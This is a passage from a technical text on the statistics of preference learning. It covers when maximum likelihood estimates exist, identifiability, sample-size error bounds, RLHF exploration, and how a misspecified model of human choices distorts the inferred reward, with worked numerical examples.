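When values depend on measured attributes, no finite estimate exists if the data are separated. For each answer, let x be the attributes of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The data are completely separated if some weights β give β·x > 0 for every answer. They are quasi-completely separated if no β does this but some β gives β·x ≥ 0 for every answer, with strict inequality for at least one. In either case, adding ever larger multiples of that β to any estimate keeps raising the likelihood, so there is no finite peak. Otherwise the data overlap, meaning that every change of weights that affects the predictions makes at least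 one recorded answer less probable. Silvapulle (1981) and Albert and Anderson (1984) showed that a finite logistic estimate exists exactly when the data overlap. Ford's condition is the special case in which each item has its own parameter.

If the bus traveller from the conditional logit example always takes the cheapest bus, the estimated weight on price diverges to minus infinity. If the traveller takes the 2-euro bus once in ten trips and the 1-euro bus otherwise, the data overlap and the estimate is −2.23.

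Separation becomes almost certain when there are too many features per answer. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) locates the threshold for large samples with normally distributed features. A finite estimate almost certainly exists below the threshold and almost certainly doesn't above it. If the answers are fair coin flips unrelated to the features, the threshold is one feature for every two answers. It falls as the features predict the answers better, and approaches zero as their effect on the answers grows without limit. A finite estimate is therefore less likely to exist for a person with clear, consistent preferences than for an erratic one.

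Sablica and colleagues prove one criterion for when the choice, ranking and rating models in their polyhedral family have a finite estimate. If the noise has a positive density everywhere, a finite estimate exists exactly when every change in the parameters that loosens some of the inequalities behind the recorded answers also tightens at least one other. If the noise is also strictly log-concave, that estimate is unique, apart from parameter changes that don't affect the probability of the recorded answers.

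One linear program can test the criterion. Sablica and colleagues applied it to a survey of 300 people in Austria about sharing health data, where the fit had produced enormous coefficients and no standard errors. They traced the problem to four respondents, who all rated their own knowledge as high, had little trust in the insurer and chose the lowest level of willingness, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

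*Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* (2026) examines a family of models in which only the logistic member has a concave log-likelihood for every design. These models use a link function to set each option's odds against a fixed reference option. With heavy-tailed links, such as one based on the Cauchy distribution, a finite estimate can exist for separated data and fail to exist for overlapping data. A learner who wants a model that can give finite estimates for separated data therefore has to give up guaranteed concavity.

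### Identifiability

Identifiability depends only on the design, not on the answers. The analyst must first fix the overall level of the values. Wu and colleagues show that the analyst can do this by setting any weighted sum of the values to zero, as long as the weights do not sum to zero. They recommend setting the unweighted sum to zero because this minimises the total variance of the estimates.

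After that, the comparison graph must be connected. Suppose the values λ move in a direction d, so that item i changes at rate d_i. From the second derivatives that Wu and colleagues give, the Bradley–Terry curvature in that direction is

Σ n_ij F(λ_i − λ_j)(1 − F(λ_i − λ_j))(d_i − d_j)²,

where n_ij is the number of times the person compared i with j. The sum is zero only if d_i = d_j for every compared pair. In a connected graph all the d_i must then be equal, and fixing the overall level rules that out. The log-likelihood is therefore strictly concave. But if a person has compared only A with B and C with D, raising A and B together changes no probability. Even if both pairs have mixed results, the peaks form a line.

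When options are described by features, the best estimate is unique only if the differences between the options' features span the whole feature space. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient both for the Plackett–Luce model to be identifiable and for its log-likelihood to be strictly concave. In their example, a manufacturer observes two customers choosing between two cars, and the more expensive car has better fuel economy. The unknown weights describe how a customer's income changes the appeal of price and of fuel economy. Weights of −1 and 8/3 give the same choice probabilities for these customers and cars as weights of 1 and 0, but the first pair implies that richer people prefer cheaper cars, other things being equal, and the second implies the opposite.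 Data on choices involving a third car could distinguish the two pairs.

Even when these conditions hold, some ambiguity remains, because some changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged and different mixtures of people can produce the same answers.

### What a prior adds

A normal prior on the values guarantees a finite estimate. Its logarithm falls without limit in every direction and the log-likelihood is never above zero, so their sum peaks at finite values. The prior's curvature makes that peak unique. Newman instead uses a logistic prior, which has the same effect as adding two fictitious comparisons for each item, one win and one loss against an average item with value 0. These additions ensure that the win graph is always strongly connected.

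The table shows the estimates for the three-item record after the deletion, when A has won all three comparisons with B. Each prior is centred on zero and applies independently to each value.

| Prior on each value | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | Fitted probability of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 1.10 | 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
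| Logistic | 1.50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

All three priors give a finite answer, but A's lead ranges from 1.00 to 2.53 on the same data. The priors also shrink B's lead over C, which already had a finite estimate. An analyst who reports such figures should therefore report the prior too. More comparisons between A and B would eventually outweigh the prior. In the car example, however, no amount of data from those two customers and two cars can separate the two pairs of weights, so the prior alone would determine the choice between them.

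A Bayesian learner keeps the whole posterior distribution over preferences, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the prior and likelihood are both log-concave, so is the posterior. The points where its density exceeds any given level then form a convex set, so the most credible values form one region without gaps. By Prékopa's theorem, the posterior for a single value or difference is log-concave too. Sampling is also more reliable, because the posterior has no minor peaks where a method that moves in small steps could get stuck.

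A single peak also makes it reasonable to approximate the posterior by a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature, although the approximation can be poor when there are few answers. With a flat prior and three wins for A in four comparisons, the approximation for A's lead over B has mean 1.10 and standard deviation 1.15. The exact posterior is skewed to the right, with mean 1.50 and standard deviation 1.43. With thirty wins in forty, the approximate mean is still 1.10, the exact mean is 1.13, and both standard deviations are 0.37. If A wins every time, a flat prior gives no valid posterior, because the likelihood levels off as the lead grows and the area under it is infinite.

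### How a unique answer can be wrong

If the person in the original three-item record also compares A with C four times and prefers C three times, both graphs are connected as required and the log-likelihood is strictly concave. Each item has won four of its eight comparisons, so the unique estimate gives all three the same value. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair split three to one. More answers in the same proportions, however many, would not change the estimate, because no set of values can represent a cycle.

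Maximum likelihood can give the wrong estimate even when the model is correct. Peng and colleagues note that it is inconsistent in the Rasch model if the number of items stays fixed while the number of people grows, because each new person adds another unknown ability. Suppose a test has two items, the second harder than the first by δ. People who get both right or both wrong have infinite ability estimates and provide no information about δ. Among those who get exactly one right, the share who succeed on the easier item approaches F(δ). Maximum likelihood estimates their abilities as midway between the two difficulties, so the predicted share is F(δ̂/2), where δ̂ is the estimated gap. Matching the two shares gives δ̂ = 2δ, so the estimate approaches twice the true gap as more people take the test. A learner that fits a separate leniency for each rater, with only a few ratings from each,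 runs the same risk. Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the error by conditioning on each person's total score, which removes the abilities from the formula and matches the observed share to F(δ̂) directly.

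## How well does curvature protect against too little data?

Even when the model is right and the estimate is unique, a small sample can put the estimate far from the truth. Chance variation in the answers tilts the log-likelihood, which moves its peak by an amount that depends on the curvature.

### From a tilted curve to a wrong estimate

Let t* be the true lead of A over B, t̂ the estimate, and ℓ the average log-likelihood per answer. With unlimited data ℓ would peak at t*, so its slope there would be zero. With a finite record the slope at t* is some small number s. Between t* and t̂ the slope must change from s to zero, and it changes at a rate equal to the curvature. If the curvature is at least c all the way, then

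|t̂ − t*| ≤ |s| / c.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for many items and use it to derive their error bounds. Similarly, any value whose average log-likelihood is within h of the peak lies within √(2h/c) of t̂, so stopping the optimiser slightly short of the peak adds little error if c is large.

For the logistic link, s is the observed share of answers that pick A, minus F(t*). Its standard deviation over n answers is √(F(1 − F)/n). Dividing by the curvature F(1 − F) gives the usual large-sample standard error of the estimate, 1/√(nF(1 − F)). To reduce this error to 0.25, a learner needs 64 answers if the two options are equally good, 152 if the lead is 2, and about 2,400 if the lead is 5. People with strong preferences answer more consistently, which makes s smaller, but the curvature shrinks faster, so the standard error grows.

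### A bound for many items

Shah and colleagues study n comparisons among d items, with the pairs chosen before any answers arrive. The items' values sum to zero, and each lies between −B and B. The input to F is the difference between two values divided by the known noise scale σ, so it lies between −2B/σ and 2B/σ. On that range, they require the second derivative of −log F to be at least γ > 0.

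Under these assumptions, the published version of the paper by Shah and colleagues bounds the expected squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate, summed over all items, by

C · (ζ²/γ²) · σ² · d / (λ₂(L) · n).

C is a fixed number. ζ is the largest slope of F on the range, divided by F(1 − F) at the edge of the range, and it limits how hard one answer can pull on the estimate. (The 2015 preprint prints ζ/γ in this bound, but its own proof gives the squares.)

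L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records how often each pair comes up. For any set of errors v in the values, vᵀLv is the average of (v_i − v_j)² over the n comparisons. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, λ₂(L), is the smallest value vᵀLv can take when the errors sum to zero and their squares sum to one, so it is low if some pattern of errors hardly affects the differences between compared items. The proof first bounds the error in those differences by an amount that doesn't depend on the graph, then divides by λ₂(L) to bound the error in the values themselves.

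Shah and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have a worst-case error below a constant times σ²d²/n. On a well-connected graph, λ₂(L) is of order 1/d, so maximum likelihood matches this rate when B is fixed. The constants depend heavily on B, however. The table gives these constants for the logistic link with σ = 1.

| Value bound B | Largest difference | γ | ζ²/γ² | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
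| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 514 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 1.7 billion | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 22,000 |

(For B = σ = 1 the paper gives γ as 0.25 and ζ as 1.43, but its definitions lead to 0.105 and 2.38. The figure 0.25 is the curvature at a difference of zero, where it is highest.)

The fourth column makes the logistic model look worse than it is. The bound has to cover every link that meets the assumptions, so it allows a single answer to pull with strength up to ζ, which is 101 at B = 3. With the logistic link, the pull never exceeds 1, and in large samples 1/γ (the last column) can replace the factor ζ²/γ². That still grows roughly as e^(2B), so allowing for B = 5 instead of B = 1 may require over two thousand times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

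Some limit B on the values is unavoidable. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any estimator grows without bound as B increases. Suppose a person picks one option over another a hundred times in a row. A lead of 9.2 in value would produce that record with probability 0.99 and a lead of 13.8 with probability 0.9999, so we can hardly tell from the record which lead is correct.

Their estimator also uses B, since it searches only between −B and B. This guarantees a finite estimate even after a unanimous record, but that estimate then lies at a limit the analyst chose. If the person's true preferences are stronger than B allows, more data will not correct the error.

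### Which pairs to compare

With ten items and 900 comparisons, spreading the comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs gives λ₂(L) = 2/9, or 0.222. Comparing only neighbours in a chain, with 100 comparisons for each of the nine links, gives 0.011. The bound is therefore about twenty times worse for the chain.

The actual loss is smaller than the bound suggests. If the ten items are equally good and the link is logistic, the large-sample standard error for the difference between two neighbours in the chain is 0.2, the same as for any two items in the all-pairs design. Errors add up along the chain, so the difference between the two end items has a standard error of 0.6. Averaged over all pairs of items, the squared error is 3.7 times that of the all-pairs design. The factor of twenty is correct only for the worst pattern of error, a gradual drift from one end of the chain to the other, but the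 bound applies it to every pattern.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error in general follows the sum of 1/λ over all the nonzero eigenvalues of L instead of depending on λ₂ alone. That would give 3.7 here too. They prove this rule only for a model in which people report the size of each difference with normally distributed error.

Long chains of comparisons do much worse than short ones. With a fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case error grows as d² in the all-pairs design, in a star (where every item is compared with one central item) and in an expander (a sparse graph without bottlenecks). For a chain, a ring or a barbell (two tightly linked groups joined by a single pair), Shah and colleagues show only that the growth lies between d³ and d⁴.

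They also tested graphs on people, recruiting 140 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of three tasks and assigning each worker at random to one of five graphs. The tasks were to judge the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. The all-pairs graph gave the best estimates and the chain gave the worst when they combined five workers' answers at a time under Thurstone's model.

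Those rankings of graphs assume that B is fixed and small. When values are far apart, the all-pairs design uses some of its comparisons on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. Suppose item X leads Y by 3, Y leads Z by 3, and the learner has 300 comparisons. If it splits them evenly between the two neighbouring pairs, the large-sample standard error of X's lead over Z is 0.54. If it splits them evenly among all three pairs, the standard error rises to 0.63, because the hundred comparisons of X with Z add almost no curvature. A good design therefore avoids long chains and compares items of similar value. The analyst can only choose such items after learning something about the values.

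### Confidence intervals for many items

A bound with an unspecified constant C cannot be used to compute a confidence interval. Han and colleagues make such intervals possible for models that are strictly log-concave in the value difference. When the compared pairs are chosen at random and their other conditions hold, the error of each estimated value, divided by its standard error, approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of items d grows.

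In the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of an item's estimate is one divided by the total curvature of its comparisons. An item that meets a hundred equally good opponents has a standard error of 0.20. The standard error rises to 0.47 if each opponent's value differs from the item's by 3, and to 2.0 if each differs by 6. Since the true values are unknown, an analyst can use the estimates in the formula instead.

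Strict log-concavity alone doesn't keep the curvature away from zero, so the theorem needs a condition on M, the gap between the best and the worst item. If every pair meets once, the condition for Bradley–Terry is that

e^(6M) · (log d)⁴ / √d

must approach zero as d grows. If M stays bounded this always happens. But raising M by 1 multiplies the first factor by 403, and it takes more than 160,000 times as many items to offset that. With a normal link the corresponding factor is M⁶e^(3M²), which grows 37 million-fold between M = 2 and M = 3.

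These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the normal approximation could hold over wider ranges than Han and colleagues have proved. But their theorem offers little assurance for the spread of values that a large, varied collection of items might have.

### Predictions about pairs that nobody compared

A learner often needs to predict a choice that it has never observed. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine how sensitive such predictions are. In any model based on value differences, i's lead over j is its lead over k plus k's lead over j. The probability that i beats j is therefore a function of two other probabilities:

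p_ij = F( F⁻¹(p_ik) + F⁻¹(p_kj) ).

In the Bradley–Terry model this amounts to multiplying odds. If i beats k with odds of 3 to 1 and k beats j with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts that i beats j with odds of 6 to 1.

The effect of a small error in p_ik on p_ij is given by a derivative, which equals the slope of F at i's lead over j divided by the slope of F at i's lead over k. This ratio can be arbitrarily large. The denominator goes to zero as p_ik approaches 0 or 1, but the numerator need not, because a large lead of i over k and a large deficit of k against j can nearly cancel. Xu and Kankanhalli prove this for every smooth, strictly increasing, symmetric link whose probabilities run from 0 to 1, so replacing the logistic link with a normal one doesn't remove the problem.

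In their example, a dataset has i beating k with probability 0.99 and k beating j with probability 0.02. Two models trained on it reproduce the 0.02 exactly but miss the 0.99 by about 1%, one at 0.9801 and the other at 0.9999. By the odds rule, the first predicts that i beats j with probability 0.50 and the second with probability 0.995. The paper prints 0.96 for the second, which doesn't follow from its own formula and understates the effect.

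Xu and Kankanhalli calculate the share of all possible combinations of p_ik and p_kj for which a small change in p_ik moves p_ij by more than a given multiple of that change. By their formula, the share is about 7% for a multiple of 2 and 0.3% for a multiple of 10. But real preferences are not spread evenly over these combinations. Where people nearly always agree, as they might about refusing a plainly dangerous request, the probabilities lie close to the corners where p_ij is most sensitive.

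The sensitivity has the same source as the sampling error. In the example, the two models differ by 5.3 in i's lead over k, but the likelihood is almost the same for both because its curvature is so low there. Estimating p_ij takes far fewer comparisons when i and j are compared directly. At the dataset's probabilities, the model gives i a 0.67 chance against j, and 25 direct comparisons would estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.09. Matching this accuracy through k would take about 840 comparisons of i with k and another 840 of k with j.

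### Avoiding the exponential cost in language-model training

Developers of language models run into this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to human comparisons and then trains the model to score well on it. In the online version, the model generates new responses during training and people compare them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF required a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with R_max, the width of the reward range. A question with one correct answer can produce a very wide range, because people almost always prefer the correct response.

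They attribute this to the low slope of F. An error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the choice probability divided by that slope. An error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward difference when that difference is zero, and 0.4 when it is 6.

Many earlier methods compared the improving model's responses with those of a fixed starting model. Once the improving model wins almost every time, these comparisons reveal little about how to improve it further. Chen and colleagues therefore train in about R_max rounds and compare responses in each round with those of the model produced by the previous round. Each round needs to improve only modestly on the previous model, so the useful comparisons stay near the steep part of F.

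They prove that if the choice probabilities are linear in known features and the true reward function is among the candidates, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best reward grows as R_max⁷/ε². This removes the exponential dependence on R_max, but ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) for every R_max from about 1.2 to 21. The theorem therefore improves on an exponential guarantee mainly when preferences are extremely lopsided.

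In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the practical gain was small. After three rounds, the new method had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods. A separate test supports the reasoning about opponents. When both responses came from the latest model, the win rate over the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds, compared with a rise from 86.8% to 89.4% when one response came from the starting model. A reward model replaced the human judges, so these results concern the efficiency of the method and not the quality of human answers.

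Comparing a response with an unsuitable alternative can also stall learning. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with one good response and two bad ones. An existing method favours responses whose value relative to the good one is uncertain, but it compares the two bad ones with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 0.16, the method remains well short of the optimum for up to exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the top of the reward range and β is the weight of a penalty for departing from the starting model. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, that is more than 10²¹ rounds.

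Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current model with one from its predecessor. They prove that the total loss during learning then depends only polynomially on every parameter of the problem. Their proof covers a finite set of responses without varying prompts, a much simpler setting than a working language model.

These results are consistent with the finding that the worst-case error grows without limit as B increases, because Shah and colleagues require an accurate value for every item. The newer methods need accuracy only among the best responses and can leave the value of a terrible response almost unknown. If the learner wants only the order of the items, wide gaps even help, and the bound that Alovisetti and colleagues prove for full rankings doesn't contain the value range. Much current theory still assumes bounded values. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness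 of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), for example, takes the fitted reward to lie between −B and B.

### Asking for more than a choice

The learner can also collect answers whose curvature doesn't shrink, such as reports of how large a difference is. Shah and colleagues' error bound for such reports assumes normally distributed noise but doesn't require a limit on the values.

However, people find it harder to give numbers. In seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues had some workers choose between items and others score each item. Orderings derived from the scores contained more errors than direct choices in six of the tasks. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 17% for scores and 6% for choices. Scoring also took longer in every task. When five workers' answers were combined, choices gave about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.168 against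 0.330), but the two were nearly equal for counting spelling mistakes. None of the workers scored differences directly, which is the better task in theory, so the tests don't show how well people would do it.

Response times can also provide information, without extra effort from the person. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option accumulates at a rate equal to the value difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two thresholds. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the thresholds at −1/2 and 1/2, which makes the choice probabilities logistic. When the value difference doubles from 5 to 10, the probability of picking the better option rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995, but the average decision time roughly halves. If the two choices are scored as −1/2 and 1/2, the average score divided by the average time equals the value difference,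 however large it is.

*ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people infer the strength of others' preferences from how fast they respond, but cautions that the relation between time and strength is complicated. For example, the recorded time includes the time needed to take in the question, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) accounts for this in its model. When someone compares two long texts, reading may take up most of the recorded time, and a learner that ignored this would treat slow reading as a sign of a weak preference.

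## How much error does a wrong model of the human cause?

More answers reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct a wrong model of how the person answers. Maximum likelihood still converges to the parameter value that brings the model closest, in KL divergence, to how the person actually answers. Statisticians call this value the pseudo-true parameter. Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, trace the theory to a 1967 result by Huber and to Akaike, who noticed five years later that the limit Huber had found minimises this divergence. *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling* (2026) uses the same limit for records in which each observation may depend on earlier ones, such as the successive moves of someone demonstrating a task.

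Even the closest version of a wrong model may be far from the person's real preferences. An analyst therefore needs a bound showing that a small error in the model of the human causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for such a bound in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, a person acts in a series of situations, called states, according to a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person's policy, π\*(a|s; θ\*), depends on reward parameters θ\* that the learner cannot see. The learner has a model, π̃(a|s; θ), of how someone with parameters θ would act, and fits θ to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood. Pairwise comparisons are a special case in which the state is a pair of options and the action is the choice between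 them.

The next step is to compare two errors. The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the ones the model predicts. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and θ\*.

Their Theorem 2 shows that for any allowed divergence, however small, one can construct a person who stays within it but whose inferred reward is wrong by an amount comparable to the width of the whole parameter range. In a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan described the construction as "epsilon error just in the right place".

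An example with continuous actions shows how this can happen. Suppose a person answers by setting a slider at a position a between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer a preference θ, also between 0 and 1. The learner believes that θ tilts the distribution of slider positions very slightly, with density

1 + 0.01 · (2θ − 1) · (2a − 1).

Suppose the model predicts that a person with θ = 0 leans slightly left and a person with θ = 1 leans slightly right. A person whose true preference is θ = 0 might still have a slight habit of leaning right, exactly as the model predicts for θ = 1. The divergence between this person's behaviour and the model's prediction for θ = 0 is only 0.00007, and it would take on the order of 100,000 answers to tell the two apart. But with unlimited answers, the learner infers θ = 1, the largest possible error.

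The slider measures preferences poorly, and any such example must have some weakness of this kind if the learner has unlimited data. With unlimited data, a maximum likelihood learner infers a parameter whose predictions diverge from the person's behaviour no more than the true parameter's do. Both sets of predictions nearly match the person's behaviour, so they nearly match each other. A tiny change in behaviour can therefore mislead the learner badly only if the model predicts almost the same behaviour from people with very different preferences. When two parameters a distance W apart both fit almost perfectly, any single estimate is at least W/2 from one of them, so its squared error is at least W²/4 if that parameter is the true one.

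### The bound of two over c

Strong log-concavity excludes such models. Assumption 2 of Hong and colleagues requires that, for some c > 0,

log π(a|s; θ′) ≤ log π(a|s; θ) + g · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

for every action, every state and every pair of parameters θ and θ′, where g is the gradient of log π(a|s; θ) with respect to θ. In other words, the log-probability drops away from its tangent at θ at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c.

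Under this assumption, Theorem 3 bounds the damage:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · (KL divergence between the person and the model).

If a better model of the human halves the divergence, the bound on the squared error also halves. This guarantee makes work on human models look worthwhile, because without it a better model might lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

The published proof has a gap in its last step. The expression at that point has one term evaluated at the true parameter and another at the inferred parameter, and the proof drops the second term on the grounds that it is a KL divergence and so can't be negative. But a KL divergence averages a log-ratio over answers drawn from the distribution in the ratio's numerator, and here the answers are drawn from the person's distribution at the true parameter. The term at the inferred parameter is therefore not a KL divergence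 and can have either sign.

The inequality also cannot hold for a finite record of answers. If the learner's model is exactly right, the divergence is zero, so the inequality would require the expected squared error to be zero too. But suppose a person whose true lead of A over B is 1 gives ten answers, and the learner fits the correct logistic model with the lead restricted to between −3 and 3. The expected squared error is then 0.65, all of it due to chance.

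### A version for large samples

With unlimited data, the same bound does hold. The derivation below is not in the paper by Hong and colleagues, but it uses only standard steps.

Let p be the distribution of the person's actual answers and q_θ the distribution that the learner's model predicts at θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the average of log q_θ over answers drawn from p, which is the log-likelihood per answer in an unlimited record. Let θ̂ maximise ℓ over a convex set of parameters that includes θ\*, and suppose the curvature of ℓ is at least c in every direction on that set.

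At θ̂ the function ℓ has no upward slope towards any permitted parameter, so on the way to θ\* it must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c:

(c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ\*).

Each value of ℓ is a constant minus a divergence, and the constant is the same for both. Hence

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ\*) = D(p‖q_θ\*) − D(p‖q_θ̂) ≤ D(p‖q_θ\*).

Now the discarded term, D(p‖q_θ̂), really is a divergence, because it averages over the person's actual answers. Putting the two lines together gives

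‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D(p‖q_θ\*).

If the person answers many different questions, the divergence and the curvature are both averages over those questions. In the slider example, c is about 0.00013 and the bound is about 1, which is the square of the actual error. The divergence and the curvature are both tiny, but the bound depends only on their ratio.

The derivation requires curvature only in the learner's model. It places no condition on how the person's own choices depend on their preferences, as long as the model's predictions at the true parameter are close to what the person does. In the talk, Dragan instead said that people have to act in a way that is log-concave in the reward parameters, "which probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". That condition is stronger than the theorem needs for large samples. An analyst can check the model's curvature by algebra or by computer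 before observing anyone's choices. The divergence depends on how people behave, and nobody can calculate it without knowing their true preferences.

Checking the curvature may show that the log-likelihood is not strongly concave. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a navigation task that violates this assumption. Strong concavity also implies that a single reward fits the data best, which is not true of most real problems, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

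### When a wrong model does no harm

Keeping the discarded term gives a sharper bound:

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · [ D(p‖q_θ\*) − D(p‖q_θ̂) ].

The bracket measures how much better the best-fitting parameter describes the person than the true parameter does. If the true parameter fits as well as any other, the inferred reward is correct, even if no parameter fits well.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, built a dataset of this kind. They first proved that Bradley–Terry training minimises an average KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. They then took synthetic preferences that followed a Bradley–Terry model exactly and altered them so that no Bradley–Terry model could reproduce them, but the closest one stayed the same.

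After 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the fitted rewards was 0.098 with the original preferences and 0.073 with the disturbed ones. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.028 with the original preferences and 0.066 with the disturbed ones. With the disturbance, the model predicted choices worse but recovered the reward about equally well. Pukdee and colleagues designed the disturbance to leave the target in place, so the result confirms where the estimate converges but doesn't measure how far an ordinary human quirk would move it.

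### One random answer in ten

Suppose the true lead of A over B is 1, and the person answers according to the logistic model nine times out of ten and by coin flip otherwise. The learner fits an ordinary logistic model that doesn't account for the coin flips, with the lead restricted to the range from −3 to 3.

The coin flips lower the probability that the person picks A from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. With an unlimited record, the learner therefore estimates t as 0.885, the value at which F(t) = 0.708. The squared error is 0.013.

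The divergence between 0.708 and 0.731 is 0.00134. The logistic curvature is lowest at the ends of the range, where it equals 0.0452. The bound on the squared error is therefore 2 × 0.00134 / 0.0452 = 0.059, about four and a half times the actual value.

The bound is loose mostly because of the range. Widening the range lowers the smallest curvature that the bound has to allow for, which loosens the bound even though the person and the estimate stay the same.

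| Permitted lead | Smallest curvature c | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.000045 | 59 | 0.013 |

Only the curvature between the estimate and the truth matters for the derivation. Between 0.885 and 1 it is at least 0.197, which gives a bound of 0.0136, very close to the actual 0.0131. An analyst who doesn't know the truth can't use that figure directly, but other evidence that preferences are moderate would justify a narrow range and give a much stronger guarantee.

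A learner might instead build the coin flips into the model and predict A with probability 0.05 + 0.9F(t). The divergence at the true lead is then zero, and unlimited data give exactly the right answer. But the theorem no longer applies, because the model's expected log-likelihood bends upwards near t = −3, where its curvature is −0.13, so no positive c exists on the range from −3 to 3. Mixed and nested logit involve a similar trade-off between realism and the guarantee when the analyst also estimates their noise structure. Comparing two human models by this bound requires dividing each model's divergence by its curvature. A model that reduces the divergence can still have a worse bound if it reduces the curvature by a larger factor.

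### Adding the sampling error back

The estimate differs from θ̂ by chance because real records are finite, and θ̂ differs from the truth because the model is wrong. In the coin-flip example, the standard error after n answers is about 2.2/√n, while the error from the wrong model stays at 0.115. The two are equal at about 370 answers. After that, more answers mostly make the learner more confident in a wrong value.

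Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a bound that separates these parts in a harder setting. Their learner can't observe everything that matters, such as a user's goals or mood, so it infers this hidden state from what the user writes or clicks. To do this, it uses a slightly wrong model learned from earlier data. The model's error affects the learner's beliefs about the hidden state, which affect the features that describe each option, and then the reward.

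Their bound on the reward error has three terms. The first is a sampling term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate. The second is a mismatch term that depends on the accuracy of the learned model, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce it. The third is a bias from the regularisation used to stabilise the fit.

Errors in belief could also build up over a long interaction, since the wrong model is used again at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out with a mixing condition. The hidden state's dependence on its past must fade quickly enough, and a number α that they calculate from the transition and observation probabilities must be below 1. The expected error in belief then never exceeds 1/(1 − α) times the error from one step, which is ten times that error when α = 0.9. They also assume that people choose between options exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so their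 bound covers a wrong model of the user's situation but would need another term to cover a wrong model of the user's choices.

### Several parameters at once

Assumption 2 demands curvature from every single answer, and with more than one unknown parameter a pairwise answer can't supply it. Let β hold the unknown weights on the options' features, and let d be the chosen option's features minus the rejected one's. With two options, the curvature of conditional logit reduces to the matrix

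F(β · d) · (1 − F(β · d)) · ddᵀ.

Moving β at right angles to d doesn't change the probability of the answer, so the curvature in all those directions is zero. For example, if two flats differ only in rent, the learner can't infer from one choice between them how much the tenant minds a long commute. A choice from a larger menu of k options can give curvature in more directions, but in at most k − 1.

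The large-sample derivation avoids the problem because it uses the curvature of the average log-likelihood. Here c is the curvature in the weakest direction, where the questions as a whole provide the least information. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which uses comparisons to personalise language models, assumes the corresponding condition that the average of ddᵀ is positive definite. Under that condition and with bounded features, a Bayesian learner with a misspecified Bradley–Terry model converges to the same weights as maximum likelihood.

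The choice of questions therefore affects how much protection the learner has against a wrong model. For example, suppose a tenant's true weights on rent and commute are both 1, and the tenant again answers one question in ten at random. Each question varies only one feature, by one unit, and the learner restricts both weights to between −3 and 3. If half the questions are about rent and half about commute, c is 0.0226 and the bound on the total squared error is 0.12. If 95% are about rent, c falls to 0.0023 and the bound rises to 1.2.

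The actual error is 0.026 for both sets of questions, because each weight comes out at 0.885 regardless of the mix of questions. But the bound must also cover worse cases, such as a human bias that appears only in questions about the commute. When those questions are 5% of the data, even a large bias in them hardly raises the average divergence, and no other data corrects the weight on commuting.

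### Distance is not the same as harm

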